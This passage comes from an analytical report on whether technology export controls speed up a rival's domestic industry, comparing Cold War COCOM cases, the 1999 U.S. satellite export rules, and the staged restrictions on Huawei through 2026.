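Moscow had meanwhile announced that it would equip compressor stations with Soviet turbines. Its engineers had been working on a 25-megawatt machine since the 1970s, and they now got the money and attention of a crash program. A 16-megawatt unit, adapted from an airliner engine, proved more useful and became standard on Soviet gas pipelines. But it entered production in 1982, so most of the design work probably came before the sanctions.

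Washington therefore gave the Soviet Union a reason to build its own turbines but didn't cut off its foreign supply. Even so, the restrictions don't appear to have created the Soviet turbine industry. Soviet engineers already had designs, and Moscow took the European machines when it could get them.

The lasting damage was to relations among the allies. Wallerstein and Snyder report that no other COCOM country afterward agreed to require permission for re-exports or to make intrusive checks on how buyers used dual-use goods. Other members also came to suspect that American security arguments were a cover for foreign policy aims they did not share. This made it harder to block exports later, even when the allies agreed about the danger.

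### What the National Academies found

Two panels of the U.S. National Academies studied the controls near the end of the Cold War. The 1987 panel concluded in *Findings and Key Judgments of the Panel* that the West needed its lead in military technology and that controls helped to protect it. The panel believed that the loss of technology to the Soviet Union would have been considerably worse without the Pentagon's efforts in the early 1980s. The press coverage was much less favorable to controls. The Los Angeles Times' *High-Tech Sale Curbs Found to Sap Jobs, Funds* reported that the panel had found no significant gain in security.

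The panel complained that the lists were far too long. It asked the Pentagon why some ordinary memory chips still mattered militarily and got no answer. A law required the Commerce Department to lift controls on goods that buyers could readily get elsewhere, but in four years the department had supported doing so in only three of its twenty assessments. Some products had become "technological commodities", which companies made and traded in such volume that nobody could control them. Encryption software would soon raise the same difficulty.

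A consultant to the panel estimated that the controls cost the American economy about $9.3 billion in 1985. This included lost sales to other Western countries as well as to the Soviet bloc, because American re-export rules gave foreign companies a reason to buy elsewhere. The panel had no comparable figure for the benefits and said the available data did not allow a full cost-benefit analysis, so the estimate cannot show that the costs exceeded the benefits.

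Four years later, the National Academies' *Finding Common Ground* (1991) recommended keeping some controls but making them far fewer and fully multilateral. It found that the Soviet Union and its allies were still diverting Western technology through 1990. It also judged that, with many countries able to supply advanced goods, widespread unilateral controls had become counterproductive, mainly because they hurt American exporters and relations with allies. Neither panel found that controls had made Soviet industry stronger.

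### Why pipe and not computers?

The three cases differed in several ways at once.

| | Computers | Large-diameter pipe | Pipeline turbines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period of denial | About 1950 to the early 1990s, looser in the 1970s | 1962 to 1966 | December 1981 to November 1982 |
| Allied support | Fairly strong, with many exceptions | Patchy | Almost none |
| Soviet response | Copies of IBM machines, about seven years late | 40-inch pipe in 1963 | Faster work on existing designs |
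| What followed | A lasting lag | Large imports of wider pipe | European turbines, as planned |

Complexity is part of the explanation. Making wide pipe is difficult, but one well-equipped plant can do it by shaping and welding good steel plate. A computer industry needs chips, storage devices, software and people to keep everything running, and weakness in any of these harms the whole industry. But complexity cannot be the full explanation, since the Soviet Union built excellent rockets and nuclear weapons, which are also complex.

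How fast the technology was advancing probably mattered more. If the computing power available at a given price doubles every two years, a country seven years behind gets about one eleventh of the power for its money, but pipe that is seven years out of date still carries oil. When the standard pipe diameter increased from 40 inches to 56, Soviet mills fell behind in pipe too.

Allied unity does not explain why Soviet pipe did better than Soviet computers. The allies were more united on computers, so if tighter denial had given domestic industry a stronger push, computers should have done better. Unity did determine whether the Soviet Union was denied a technology at all, and there was hardly any denial of the turbines.

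Levin and colleagues and Lind and Mastanduno both give the most weight to the Soviet economic system as an explanation. Managers had output quotas to meet, so a factory that stopped to install a new process risked missing its target. Firms also had few direct links with suppliers in other industries. But the same planners and the same kind of managers produced the pipe, so the system alone cannot explain why one effort succeeded and the other did not. The system must have suited pipe better. A ministry can order a plant to make so many tons of 40-inch pipe and check whether it did, but it cannot easily order hundreds of factories and institutes to keep improving parts that have to work together.

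### How much of this applies to China

Levin and colleagues conclude that the United States has only a "narrow window" in which to constrain another country's technology. Denying imports to a country that is too backward changes little because it cannot use them, and a country that is advanced enough does not need them. In their account, the Soviet Union was too backward. They do not draw this inference, but a country that cannot make good use of imports may also be unable to respond to losing them. If so, the Soviet failure to catch up would be equally weak evidence that denial works and that it doesn't backfire.

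The arguments about complexity and pace apply best to China. Advanced chips are harder to make than anything COCOM controlled, and they keep improving, so a Chinese firm that copies the current model may find, as the Ryad engineers did, that it is outdated by the time the copy is ready. These arguments are weaker for products that only need to be good enough. The Soviet Union, for example, was a serious military threat for decades with inferior electronics.

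Allied unity will be harder to get than it was in the Cold War. Trade with the Warsaw Pact never exceeded 10% of the COCOM countries' total trade, while China is the largest trading partner of Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, as Lind and Mastanduno point out. Washington also negotiates with each ally separately, and Chinese firms have used the gaps between announcements to stockpile. The United States and a few close allies still hold most of the critical technology, an advantage they also had in the Cold War.

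The Soviet economic system is the part of the Cold War case that applies least to China, and the two papers disagree about how much the two systems have in common. In 2023, Levin and colleagues thought that China shared enough Soviet weaknesses to hold it back. State-owned and mixed-ownership companies did about two thirds of corporate research in 2019, and universities did little. In 2025, Lind and Mastanduno pointed to Chinese firms' 80% share of the world supply of lithium-ion batteries, and to DeepSeek, as signs that China can absorb foreign technology and improve on it. Their argument is stronger. They also suggest that controls may be making China more capable, but they rely on recent Chinese successes for this claim because the closest precedent in COCOM's history involved only steel pipe and lasted only a few years.

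The 2007 rule on military end users is a better guide than the Soviet case to how Chinese firms respond to controls. Liu and colleagues found that companies not owned by the state accounted for most of the rise in innovation that followed the rule. The Soviet Union had no such companies, so its planners had to notice each shortage and organize the response.

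## Did the 1999 satellite rules create foreign competitors?

In the 1990s American companies built most of the world's commercial communications satellites. In March 1999 the United States went back to licensing these satellites for export as if they were weapons, and over the next few years European manufacturers won a larger share of the market. Most of the American decline probably had causes other than the new rules, but opponents of strict export controls have used the episode as a warning ever since. Congress was worried about China, not Europe, when it changed the rules.

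### From Commerce back to State

The State Department licensed all satellites as munitions until 1992, when the first Bush administration gave the Commerce Department responsibility for some communications satellites. No other country controlled them as munitions, and American manufacturers wanted the same treatment as their competitors. In March 1996 President Clinton ordered the rest moved to Commerce, and the transfer was complete by October, according to The Space Review's *A short history of export control policy*.

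Chinese rockets carrying American-built satellites failed in January 1995 and February 1996. Hughes had built the first satellite, and Loral had built the second, Intelsat 708. After the second failure, an insurance broker refused to cover further launches until the Chinese launch company explained what had gone wrong. The company set up a review committee that included engineers from Loral and Hughes but, as Hoffner (2020) notes in *The Myth of "ITAR-Free"*, no American officials.

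The committee disagreed with the Chinese diagnosis and wrote its own report, which suggested two other possible causes. The Pentagon later concluded that the report had very likely led Chinese engineers to the real cause. A rocket that can put a satellite into orbit has a lot in common with a ballistic missile, so the two companies may have helped China improve its missiles, and they had no State Department license for the work. Loral paid $20 million to settle the charges, and Boeing, which had bought Hughes's satellite business, paid $32 million.

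A congressional committee described the affair in the Cox Report of 1999. By then Congress had already passed a defense law that returned control of communications satellite exports to the State Department from March 15, 1999. The law tightened the rules on satellites, but the engineers had given China advice about rockets, and the State Department had never given up control of rocket technology.

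### What a sale now involved

CSIS's *Preserving America's Strength in Satellite Technology* (2002) counted nine licenses in a typical sale. The manufacturer needed one to market the satellite and another to work with the customer on its design. It needed others to ship the satellite and its fuel, give data to insurers, arrange the launch and investigate anything that went wrong afterward.

Sales to allies also needed licenses, though some of the requirements were lighter. The company had to pay for a Pentagon monitor to attend meetings with foreigners, unless it got an exemption for a close ally. Congress had to receive notice of any contract worth at least $50 million, or $100 million for close allies, according to *Export Controls and the U.S. Defense Industrial Base* (Van Atta, Bittmann and colleagues, 2008). Nearly every sale of a large communications satellite would have required this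 notice, since The Space Review's *The effects of export control on the space industry* puts the average cost at $200 million to $500 million.

State also asked foreign operators for new agreements covering American satellites they already had in orbit. An official at a Nordic embassy told CSIS that it was hard to see how anyone could extract technology from a satellite in space. ITAR had no threshold for American content, so a $15 American part could bring a $100 million European satellite under State's control. Commerce's threshold had been 25% of the satellite's value.

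State denied only about 1% of license applications from 2003 to 2006, according to the Air Force Research Laboratory's *Defense Industrial Base Assessment* (2007), which drew on a mandatory survey of the space industry. Delay was the bigger problem. A company could not hold technical discussions with a foreign customer until State approved an agreement covering them, and the average wait for approval rose from 52 days in 2003 to 106 in 2006.

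Under the 1999 rules, allied customers could still buy American satellites, though more slowly and with less certainty about delivery, while Chinese customers were almost completely cut off. For example, the State Department blocked the launch in China of ChinaSat-8, an American-built satellite, from 1998 until at least 2006.

### The evidence for backfire

Critics most often cite the American share of world revenue from satellite manufacturing, which fell from 63% in 1996–1998 to 41% in 2002–2005, according to the Air Force Research Laboratory. Companies in the survey also reported losing $2.35 billion in foreign sales between 2003 and 2006 because of licensing problems. This was equal to about 17% of the industry's foreign sales but only about 1% of its total revenue, because most of its customers were American. The estimate also left out business that companies had never tried to win.

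BIS surveyed the industry again for its *U.S. Space Industry "Deep Dive" Assessment* (2014). Hoffner reports estimated lost sales of $988 million to $2 billion for 2009 to 2012. In the same survey, 257 companies said the rules had encouraged foreign organizations to design out or avoid American space products, and 223 said the rules had encouraged foreigners to offer "ITAR-free" products.

The French company Alcatel Space began marketing ITAR-free satellites in 2002. It said they contained no parts controlled by the State Department, so customers could launch them on Chinese rockets without US approval. Alcatel's market share rose from about 10% in 1998 to more than 20% in 2004. According to American companies, the European Space Agency also told European firms to find non-American suppliers and paid to develop competing parts. One result was a redesigned star tracker, an instrument that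 works out which way a satellite is pointing, with French components in place of American ones.

This is good evidence that some foreign firms tried to avoid American parts and that Alcatel saw a commercial advantage in saying so, but weaker evidence of how much business American companies lost. Burris's law thesis, *Tilting at windmills* (2010), points out that the surveyed companies stood to gain from lighter regulation. A company that loses a contract to a European competitor may also find it easier to blame U.S. regulation than its own price or product.

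### Why the market shares differ

Accounts of how far the American share fell differ because they count different things. Some report a fall from 83% to 50%, and others report a fall of only ten percentage points.

| What is counted | Before the change | After the change | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue from all satellites, including government ones | 63% (1996–1998) | 41% (2002–2005) | Air Force Research Laboratory |
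| Commercial communications satellites launched | 84% (1994–1998) | 65% (2002–2006) | Air Force Research Laboratory |
| Commercial communications satellites launched to geostationary orbit | 72% (1994–1998) | 62% (2002–2006) | Air Force Research Laboratory |
| Commercial satellites for geostationary orbit, by manufacturer | 68% (1995–1999) | 58% (2000–2006) | Van Atta and colleagues |
| Orders open to foreign bidders | About 80% (before 1999) | About 60% (by 2006) | Burris |
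| Manufacturing of commercial communications satellites | 83% (average before 1999) | 50% (by early 2006) | The Space Review |

Much of the difference comes from Iridium and Globalstar, two American companies that launched large fleets of small satellites into low orbits in the late 1990s. American manufacturers built most of these satellites, which raised the American share for a few years. The fall in the American share of launches shrinks from 19 percentage points to 10 when counting only geostationary satellites, which are much larger and stay above a fixed point on the equator.

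The drop from 83% to 50% is larger partly because it appears to be measured from a multi-year average to the latest figure. Satellite companies sell so few units that one year's figures can be very misleading. Van Atta and colleagues put the American share of geostationary satellite revenue at 37% in 2005 and 75% in 2006.

The best measure for judging the rules is probably American manufacturers' share of geostationary satellites over several years, since these satellites made up most of the export market. That share fell by about ten percentage points, which is substantial but less than half the loss implied by the best-known figure.

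### Hoffner's objections

Hoffner argues that the rules did not cause even this much damage. His most striking evidence is that the American share of manufacturing revenue was returning to its old level by 2009 and reached 69% in 2013, higher than before 1999, while the State Department's rules were still in force. The data in studies blaming the rules usually ended before the recovery.

He also objects to the dates, because the industry records a satellite's revenue in the year of its launch, often three years or more after the order. Much of the revenue from 1996 to 1998, the supposed golden age under Commerce, therefore came from satellites ordered in the early 1990s under State Department rules. Alcatel's first ITAR-free satellite did not add to European revenue until its launch in April 2005, when the American share had already been low for years.

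The annual revenue figures in the Air Force Research Laboratory's study support this objection. American manufacturers received about $7.9 billion of the world's $12.4 billion in 1998, but only $3.8 billion of $9.5 billion in 2001. Their share had already fallen to 40%, and it stayed near that level through 2006. Many of the satellites launched in 2001 were ordered before the new rules took effect or within a year afterward. Some customers may have seen the rules coming, but it is hard to believe that the rules did most of their damage this quickly.

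A crash in the telecommunications industry better explains the timing. Iridium and Globalstar went bankrupt, and a third American company, Teledesic, canceled plans for a large fleet. A general slump would not by itself have changed the American share, but this one reduced it because American manufacturers had depended so heavily on these fleets. The manufacturers' revenue fell by more than half between 1998 and 2001, while revenue elsewhere rose from about $4.5 billion to $5.7 billion.

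Finally, a State Department investigation found that the leading satellite sold as ITAR-free, the Spacebus 4000 built by Alcatel and its successor Thales Alenia Space, contained controlled American parts. Some American suppliers had shipped them without the necessary licenses and later paid fines. By 2013 Thales had dropped its ITAR-free satellites. European manufacturers had found replacements for some American parts, but their most successful product sold as independent of the United States still relied on American suppliers.

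### What the recovery could hide

Hoffner's 69% is a poor measure of how American companies were doing abroad. It comes from the Satellite Industry Association, whose revenue figures in the Air Force Research Laboratory's study included government satellites. The American government buys many satellites, mostly from American companies, so a few expensive military satellites could have raised the American share in 2013 even if no foreign customers had come back. The fall from 63% to 41% has the same problem.

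His point about the early 1990s also has limits. State's rules were stricter after 1998, when it extended them to more components and more kinds of technical data, and the Pentagon monitored more meetings. European manufacturers had also entered the market aggressively in the mid-1990s, so a Canadian company that disliked the paperwork could buy from Europe more easily in 2000 than in 1990. Even if American companies dominated the market under the old rules, they could still lose customers under the new ones.

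CSIS argues that satellite controls worked while the United States had a near monopoly, and stopped working as other countries learned to build satellites. If so, Congress acted too late, and the 1999 rules are a poor example of restricting a technology too early. Waiting longer would have given the Europeans more time to improve, but getting their governments to adopt similar rules would have helped.

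The damage is easier to see among makers of satellite parts. A large manufacturer can employ staff to handle licenses, but a small supplier may export too little to justify it. In 2006, complying with export controls cost manufacturers of finished products about 1% of their foreign sales and suppliers of the simplest components nearly 8%. Sixteen percent of the companies in the Air Force Research Laboratory's survey said they had decided not to apply for licenses in future, and a count of who builds finished satellites would not show the exports lost this way.

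CSIS reports that American suppliers' share of the parts market fell from 90% in 1995 to 56% in 2000, while the European share rose from under 10% to 34%. A Lockheed Martin executive supplied the figures, and most of that period came before the rules changed. Van Atta and colleagues found no sign, in limited data, that American parts makers had lost market share abroad. They note that European manufacturers were already buying mostly European parts before 1999. Small suppliers probably lost some foreign business because of the rules, but nobody seems to have measured how much.

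Customers changed their buying habits less than the industry's complaints suggest. Telesat, a Canadian satellite operator, bought fifteen American satellites before 1999, then ordered three in a row from Astrium, a European company. It told an American manufacturer that export controls were the reason. But Van Atta and colleagues found no other major customer that had left American manufacturers for good. Intelsat, a large international operator, also turned to Astrium in 2000 out of concern about the rules, but ordered from Loral, an American manufacturer, in 2004.

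The sources disagree about Arabsat, which serves the Arab countries. The Space Review says that Arabsat abandoned its traditional supplier, Lockheed Martin, for fear of delays. Van Atta and colleagues say that Arabsat had never bought an American satellite. They had built a database of every satellite launched from 1995 to 2006, so they are more likely to be right. If they are, Arabsat was already buying only non-American satellites before the American rules that it blamed.

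Van Atta and colleagues conclude that there is no compelling case that export controls caused the loss of market share, but they also say the controls "likely spurred" foreign governments to build up their own industries. Both can be true, because a government can start paying for replacements well before its companies win any customers. But the second claim is a judgment about motives, and European governments also wanted jobs, military independence and a navigation system that Washington could not switch off.

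The 1999 rules most likely helped European satellite companies that were already growing, but they did not create the European industry. They gave Alcatel a selling point and may have reduced American manufacturers' share of the geostationary satellite market by a few percentage points.

### Did China's own industry move faster?

None of this shows that denial made China more capable. The companies that gained from the rules were mainly French and other European firms, and some gained by selling to China. Between the rule change and early 2006, according to The Space Review, Chinese operators placed more than six orders with European and Israeli manufacturers and none for satellites under American control. Finding new suppliers to replace the one it had lost would have weakened any push in China to build its own satellites.

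China's state manufacturer developed the DFH-4, a basic design for a large communications satellite, and sold versions to Nigeria and Venezuela. The Space Review describes these customers as worried about American export policy. In 2008, Van Atta and colleagues cited a forecast of sixteen Chinese satellite programs over the following decade, all of them domestic.

There is little evidence that the American rules led to the DFH-4 beyond the fact that it came after them. China launched its first navigation test satellite in 2000, only about a year after the rules changed, so it must have begun that project earlier. It clearly wanted its own satellite industry before Congress acted.

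China remained a very small commercial competitor. Burris counts two Chinese-built commercial satellites launched between 2005 and 2009, against 73 American-built ones. This is good evidence that the rules had not quickly produced a major Chinese exporter, but it is a poor measure of Chinese capability because most of China's space work was for its own government.

Rockets differ from satellites because China was the seller. Iridium had used Chinese rockets for seven of the 21 launches of its first fleet. Once Washington stopped approving such launches, China lost American customers, along with foreign ones whose satellites contained American parts. It also lost a source of advice, since the Intelsat 708 review had happened because a foreign customer's insurer wanted to know why the rocket failed. Alcatel's satellites brought back some of the business from 2005. China put its first astronaut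 into orbit in 2003, so the loss did not stop its rocket program, but it may have slowed it. Hoffner lists the effect of the rules on China's pace as a subject for future research.

In November 2014, export control of most commercial satellites and their parts moved back to the Commerce Department. This made sales to allies easier, but Congress had insisted on keeping the embargo on China, including for foreign satellites with American parts. Hoffner thinks China had been the main market for ITAR-free satellites. If he is right, the reform preserved the strongest reason for designing out American parts, which was selling to China, and removed only the weaker one, saving allied customers time and paperwork.

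## What happened when Huawei was cut off in stages?

Huawei lost its foreign suppliers much more slowly than Chinese satellite buyers, whom the 1999 rules shut out almost at once. Huawei makes phones and telecom network equipment, and its subsidiary HiSilicon designs chips. Washington restricted its supplies in steps from May 2019 to May 2024, and most of the steps left Huawei some way to keep buying. Huawei is almost certainly weaker than it would have been with free access to foreign chips, but the restrictions gave it a reason to organize a Chinese supply chain, which it had not needed before.

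### ZTE's three months without American parts

Huawei got an early warning from the 2018 ban on ZTE, its smaller rival. ZTE had paid $892 million in penalties for supplying equipment to Iran and North Korea. In March 2018 it told BIS that it had made false statements about disciplining 39 employees involved in the violations. BIS responded on April 15 by barring American companies from selling to ZTE. The ban covered even off-the-shelf components, according to the legal alert *ZTE Export Privileges to Be Reinstated Under Terms of New Settlement Agreement* (2018), and it brought ZTE to a standstill.

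President Trump overruled his Commerce Department while he was negotiating over trade with Xi Jinping, as Bown (2020) recounts in *Export Controls*. The ban ended on July 13, after ZTE had paid another $1 billion and put $400 million in escrow, according to the law firm Thompson Hine (2018). By then, ZTE had gone 89 days without American supplies.

The ban worked as a punishment, since ZTE paid the fine and replaced its management. It did little to hold back Chinese technology, because ZTE was buying American chips again by the summer. But it showed other Chinese companies how quickly Washington could stop one of them from operating. CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls* reports that Beijing then told local governments to do everything in their power to help the chip industry. Pony Ma, the chairman of Tencent, said in May 2018 that China could not be competitive without its own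 devices, chips and operating systems, even with its advanced mobile payments.

### Sixteen months to stock up

Ten months after ZTE's reprieve, BIS put Huawei and 68 of its affiliates on the Entity List. American prosecutors had charged Huawei with violating sanctions on Iran. *Addition of Entities to the Entity List* (2019) set a "presumption of denial", meaning BIS would normally refuse a license to sell to the listed companies.

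| Date | What Washington did | What Huawei could still get |
|---|---|---|
| May 2019 | Put Huawei on the Entity List | Its own chip designs from TSMC, and many other foreign-made chips |
| May 2020 | Extended the Foreign Direct Product Rule to chips that Huawei designed | Chips already in production, until September 14, and other companies' standard chips |
| August 2020 | Extended the rule to chips that Huawei buys from anyone | Whatever BIS licensed case by case |
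| From late 2020 | Licensed some older or less sensitive chips | 4G phone chips from Qualcomm, laptop processors from Intel |
| January 2023 | Stopped approving most new licenses | Goods under existing licenses |
| May 2024 | Revoked Intel's and Qualcomm's licenses | Chips made in China, and stocks |

The Entity List covered only American goods and foreign goods with enough American content, so it was a less complete cutoff than it looked. HiSilicon's best chips, which TSMC made in Taiwan, mostly fell outside it. For a year after the listing, Huawei could therefore keep ordering the components it would have found hardest to replace.

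BIS also issued a temporary license within a week of the listing and kept extending it until August 2020. The stated aim was to give Huawei's customers time to switch to other suppliers. The license let companies maintain existing networks and phones, which mattered to rural American carriers that had bought Huawei equipment. BIS drew on the carriers' worries about unpatched phones in *Addition of Huawei Non-U.S. Affiliates to the Entity List* (2020), which ended the temporary license but kept a narrower permission for security work. The temporary license probably added much less to Huawei's stockpile than the freedom to buy from TSMC.

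Huawei also had advance warning. On February 17, 2020, the Wall Street Journal reported that the administration was considering a rule to stop chip factories abroad from using American equipment to supply China. Trump tweeted the next day that he didn't want to make it hard to do business with the United States. By late March the rule was moving ahead again, according to Bown, but BIS did not issue it until May 15.

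The May rule covered chips that Huawei designed and foreign factories made with American tools. The Federal Register's *Export Administration Regulations* (2020) allowed a factory that had started production before May 15 to keep shipping until September 14. Huawei could also still buy standard chips designed by other companies. Three months after issuing the May rule, BIS closed that gap by extending the rule to any transaction in which Huawei was the buyer, an intermediary or the final user.

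Sixteen months passed between Huawei's listing and the last shipments from TSMC. Huawei's total inventories grew from about 97 billion yuan at the end of 2018 to 167 billion a year later. CSIS says that Huawei stockpiled enough American chips to meet several years of demand before Washington closed the loopholes.

Huawei's chip stockpile helped its network equipment business more than its phone business. A telecom operator buys a modest number of base stations and keeps them for years, so stockpiled chips can support that business for a long time. Phone companies sell tens of millions of phones, and their customers expect a faster chip every year. Stockpiling could slow the decline of Huawei's phone business, but it could not provide newer chips.

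The licenses that followed amounted to a version of the sliding scale. Qualcomm could sell Huawei chips for 4G phones but not 5G ones, so Huawei's phones fell behind its competitors' but stayed on sale. Critics of denial often recommend selling a rival older products to weaken its motive for building its own. Huawei could buy Qualcomm's 4G chips for nearly three years and still released a Chinese-made 5G phone chip in August 2023. By the time BIS revoked Qualcomm's license, Huawei had gone back to using its own chips in its main phones, so the revocation probably did little damage to that part of its business. This is only one case, and Huawei had already been cut off before Washington offered it the weaker product.

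### What Huawei lost

Richard Yu, who runs Huawei's consumer business, says the company was shipping more than 240 million phones around the time of the 2019 restrictions. It had hoped to ship 300 million that year, according to *Huawei doubles down on smartphones as EV sales slow* (2026).

The listing quickly hurt Huawei outside China because Google could no longer supply its apps for new Huawei phones. Inside China, where Google's services were already unavailable, Huawei's sales held up for as long as it had chips. In the second quarter of 2020, a year after the listing, Huawei briefly became the largest phone seller in the world. The pandemic helped by depressing sales elsewhere while China recovered, but Huawei could not have done this if Washington had fully cut it off.

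Huawei's sales fell steeply once TSMC stopped supplying it with chips. In November 2020 Huawei sold Honor, its budget phone brand, so that Honor could buy foreign chips again. Part of the later fall in Huawei's shipments therefore came from selling Honor rather than from losing customers, although the restrictions led to the sale.

By 2026 Huawei was back in first place in China. TechNode's *Huawei grows as China's smartphone shipments fall 15.4% in third quarter* (2026) reports that it shipped 12.2 million phones in the quarter, about 21% of the market. The recovery has not extended overseas, where Yu says Huawei now sells only several million phones a year. These figures suggest total sales of perhaps 60 million a year, a quarter of the old level.

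Revenue has recovered better. It fell from 891 billion yuan in 2020 to 637 billion in 2021, then climbed back to 862 billion by 2024. Yicai Global's *Huawei's First-Half Profit Falls 36% Amid Record R&D Spending* (2026) reports 468 billion yuan for the first half of 2026, a pace that would beat the 2020 record. Some of the recovery comes from newer businesses, such as technology for cars. But Huawei had been growing fast, so matching its 2020 revenue is a low bar. If revenue had grown by just 5% a year after 2020, it would have reached about 1,080 billion yuan in 2024, a quarter more than the actual figure.

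Huawei is also spending far more to stay in business. It spent 121 billion yuan on research in the first half of 2026, almost as much as in the whole of 2019. That was 26% of its revenue, compared with about 15% in 2019. Profit fell by 36%, partly because of this spending and partly because memory chips cost more. Outsiders don't know how much of the research goes into replacing things Huawei used to buy, but it is probably a lot.

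### The phone chips, from 2020 to 2026

Huawei's phone chips show most clearly how far the restrictions set the company back. Chipmakers name each generation of their manufacturing process after a number of nanometers (nm). The number is no longer an actual measurement, but a smaller one means more transistors fit into the same area.

| Released | Chip | Who made it, and how |
|---|---|---|
| October 2020 | Kirin 9000 | TSMC, 5 nm |
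| August 2023 | Kirin 9000S | SMIC, second-generation 7 nm class |
| November 2025 | Kirin 9030 | SMIC, "N+3", between 7 nm and 5 nm |
| October 2026 | Kirin 9050 Pro | Two stacked chips, apparently SMIC's N+3 and the older N+2 |

The Kirin 9000S surprised many people in Washington because SMIC had made it without the most advanced lithography machines. It was an impressive chip for a Chinese factory to make, but a step backward for Huawei, whose phones had used a denser TSMC process three years earlier. TSMC had been mass-producing comparable 7 nm chips since 2018.

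More than two years later, and five years after losing TSMC, Huawei still could not get a chip made as finely as the one it had lost. TechInsights took apart and measured the Kirin 9030, and reported in *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* (2025) that its process was still significantly less dense than the 5 nm processes of TSMC and Samsung. By then Apple was using TSMC's 3 nm process.

Huawei responded in 2026 by stacking chips, one way of designing around restrictions, which Whitney and colleagues describe. Bùi reports in *Teardown shows Huawei Kirin 9050 Pro uses a 3D V-Cache-like stacked design* that a video channel had a laboratory slice the new chip open. The chip consists of two pieces of silicon bonded face to face, with most of the processing on one and memory close by on the other, so signals travel a shorter distance. Huawei says its best new phones perform 31% better than the previous generation.

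The improvement uses scarce factory capacity, because each stacked chip needs more silicon. Yu said before the launch that China's capacity for advanced chips was very limited and that the phones had to share it with Huawei's AI chips, according to AsiaOne's *Huawei unveils Mate 90 phones, leans on homegrown chip design* (2026). He hopes there will one day be enough to sell phones with these chips abroad.

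Huawei says the new chip has no American-made components (Amir 2026, *Huawei says its new smartphone chip is entirely free of any US-made components*). That is easier to achieve than independence from foreign technology. Tom's Hardware reports that SMIC developed the N+3 process with equipment bought before 2022 and some domestic tools. Huawei has replaced the American parts inside its phones, but the factory that makes the chips still needs foreign machines.

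### An operating system was easier to replace

Huawei did better with software. It introduced its own operating system, HarmonyOS, in August 2019, three months after the listing. The early phone versions could run Android apps. The current version does not use Android, and Huawei says it supports more than 450,000 apps and services.

An operating system needs good programmers and enough users to interest app developers. Huawei had the programmers and enough customers in China, where Google's app store had never been much of a competitor. Outside China, buyers who choose HarmonyOS still give up familiar apps, and Huawei is only now planning to take it to foreign markets over the next one to three years. Even so, HarmonyOS is the closest this case comes to a clear backfire. American companies lost a large Chinese user of Android, and they are unlikely to get it back by offering to supply Huawei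 again.

### From buying chips to organizing an industry

Before 2019, Huawei designed chips and left the manufacturing to TSMC, so it had no strong reason to care who made the machines in TSMC's factories. By 2026, it was at the center of a network of about 2,000 companies across the chip supply chain, according to *Innovation under Pressure* (2026), and around 30 organizations in the network were working on advanced lithography. Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, wants China's chip industry to be about 70% self-sufficient by 2028.

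The network is useful because a new toolmaker has trouble getting its first serious customer. A chip factory loses money whenever a machine ruins silicon wafers, so it prefers machines that other factories have already proved. Huawei's network gives toolmakers a place to test machines that may still fail. SiCarrier, a toolmaker backed by the Shenzhen city government, tests its machines in a local factory run by Pengxinwei, and both companies draw on former Huawei engineers. HiSilicon also appears to have designed some of the software that SiCarrier sells for testing chips. Huawei can promise to order the chips made with the new tools.

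It is not clear how well this works. As of early 2026, the Huawei-linked factories were struggling to reach commercial yields even at 14 nm, two generations behind SMIC's best. *Innovation under Pressure* describes SiCarrier's claimed scale and customer list as unverified, and says that older Chinese toolmakers remain stronger in the main types of equipment apart from lithography. Huawei has also hired engineers away from other Chinese firms, which can set back the rest of the industry even as Huawei coordinates its own suppliers. The authorities pressed SMIC to give Huawei most of its advanced capacity. The industry is splitting into two camps that duplicate some of each other's work.

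This is nonetheless some of the best evidence that controls changed Chinese behavior. Beijing set targets for domestic chipmaking tools as early as 2015, but those plans do not explain why a phone and telecom company went into the business itself. Nothing suggests that Huawei would have done so while TSMC was taking its orders. CSIS adds that Huawei does not publish what it spends on chipmaking equipment, so published figures probably understate China's total effort.

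### YMTC prepares for a ban that has not happened yet

The fear spread to companies that Washington had not restricted. In 2019 Yangtze Memory Technologies (YMTC), which makes memory chips that store data in phones and computers, began a campaign to remove American suppliers from its production lines. More than 800 people worked on it full time, including staff at YMTC's suppliers, and YMTC set up several major partnerships with Chinese toolmakers. CSIS, which takes these details from Nikkei Asia, notes that no significant American controls applied to YMTC at the time.

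The 2022 controls blocked YMTC from getting new American equipment and stopped American companies from servicing the machines it already had. YMTC has operated without new American tools since then, and by 2026 it was planning to expand into another kind of memory. It would probably have coped much worse if it had only started looking for replacements in 2022.

Three years of preparation were apparently not enough to prevent a setback. CSIS counts YMTC's branch of the industry among those where American controls reversed Chinese progress, at least for a time.

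A sudden cutoff of Huawei would have frightened YMTC at least as much as the gradual one did, and so given it as much reason to start its campaign. The ZTE ban was sudden, and it frightened people all over the Chinese technology industry. But the gradual approach also gave YMTC three years to compare Chinese machines with American ones on working production lines, while the American suppliers were still there to fix what broke.

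### Did Huawei need the push?

Defenders of the restrictions can reply that Huawei knew it was vulnerable and was preparing before it was added to the Entity List. It set up HiSilicon in 2004. On May 17, 2019, the day after the listing took effect, HiSilicon's president told her staff in a letter that they had spent years building "spare tires" for the day when American chips were no longer available. Huawei had also been working on an operating system for years.

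But the backup program mostly covered design. HiSilicon designed the backup chips with American software and relied on TSMC to make them. The program prepared Huawei for the Entity List of May 2019 but left it exposed to the Foreign Direct Product Rule a year later. Ren's current effort, called "Backup Plan 2.0", covers the manufacturing that the original left to others. Without any restrictions, Huawei would very likely still have designed its own phone chips and perhaps launched its own operating system, but it probably would not have built up a network of toolmakers or sent its best designs to SMIC.

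Huawei would have given the orders for those designs to TSMC if it could, so the May 2020 rule gave SMIC a large, demanding customer that had no better option. Denial can speed up a domestic industry in this way, and it is hard to see how SMIC would otherwise have gained so much experience with advanced phone chips.

Huawei's losses are also a poor measure of China's losses, because Washington left the same supply open to some of Huawei's Chinese competitors. Xiaomi, another Chinese phone company, is not on the Entity List and still has TSMC make its 3 nm phone chips. A Chinese customer can therefore buy a Chinese-designed phone with a more advanced chip than Huawei's.

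The restrictions made Huawei less capable and less dependent on American suppliers, and they pushed the Chinese chip industry to develop faster in at least some areas. In May 2020, Bown warned that fear of a cutoff could lead Beijing to adopt a more aggressive industrial policy. Most of the Chinese response came afterward, which makes his warning more persuasive than explanations made in hindsight. It is still unclear whether the restrictions shortened China's path to parity, or by how many years, because by late 2025 Huawei's chips had not matched even those TSMC sold it in 2020.

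### If the cutoff had come all at once

If BIS had applied the full August 2020 rule in May 2019, with no grace period, Huawei would have lost access to TSMC sixteen months earlier and would have had to rely on a much smaller stockpile of chips. It would never have released the Kirin 9000, and its phone sales would probably have collapsed about a year earlier.

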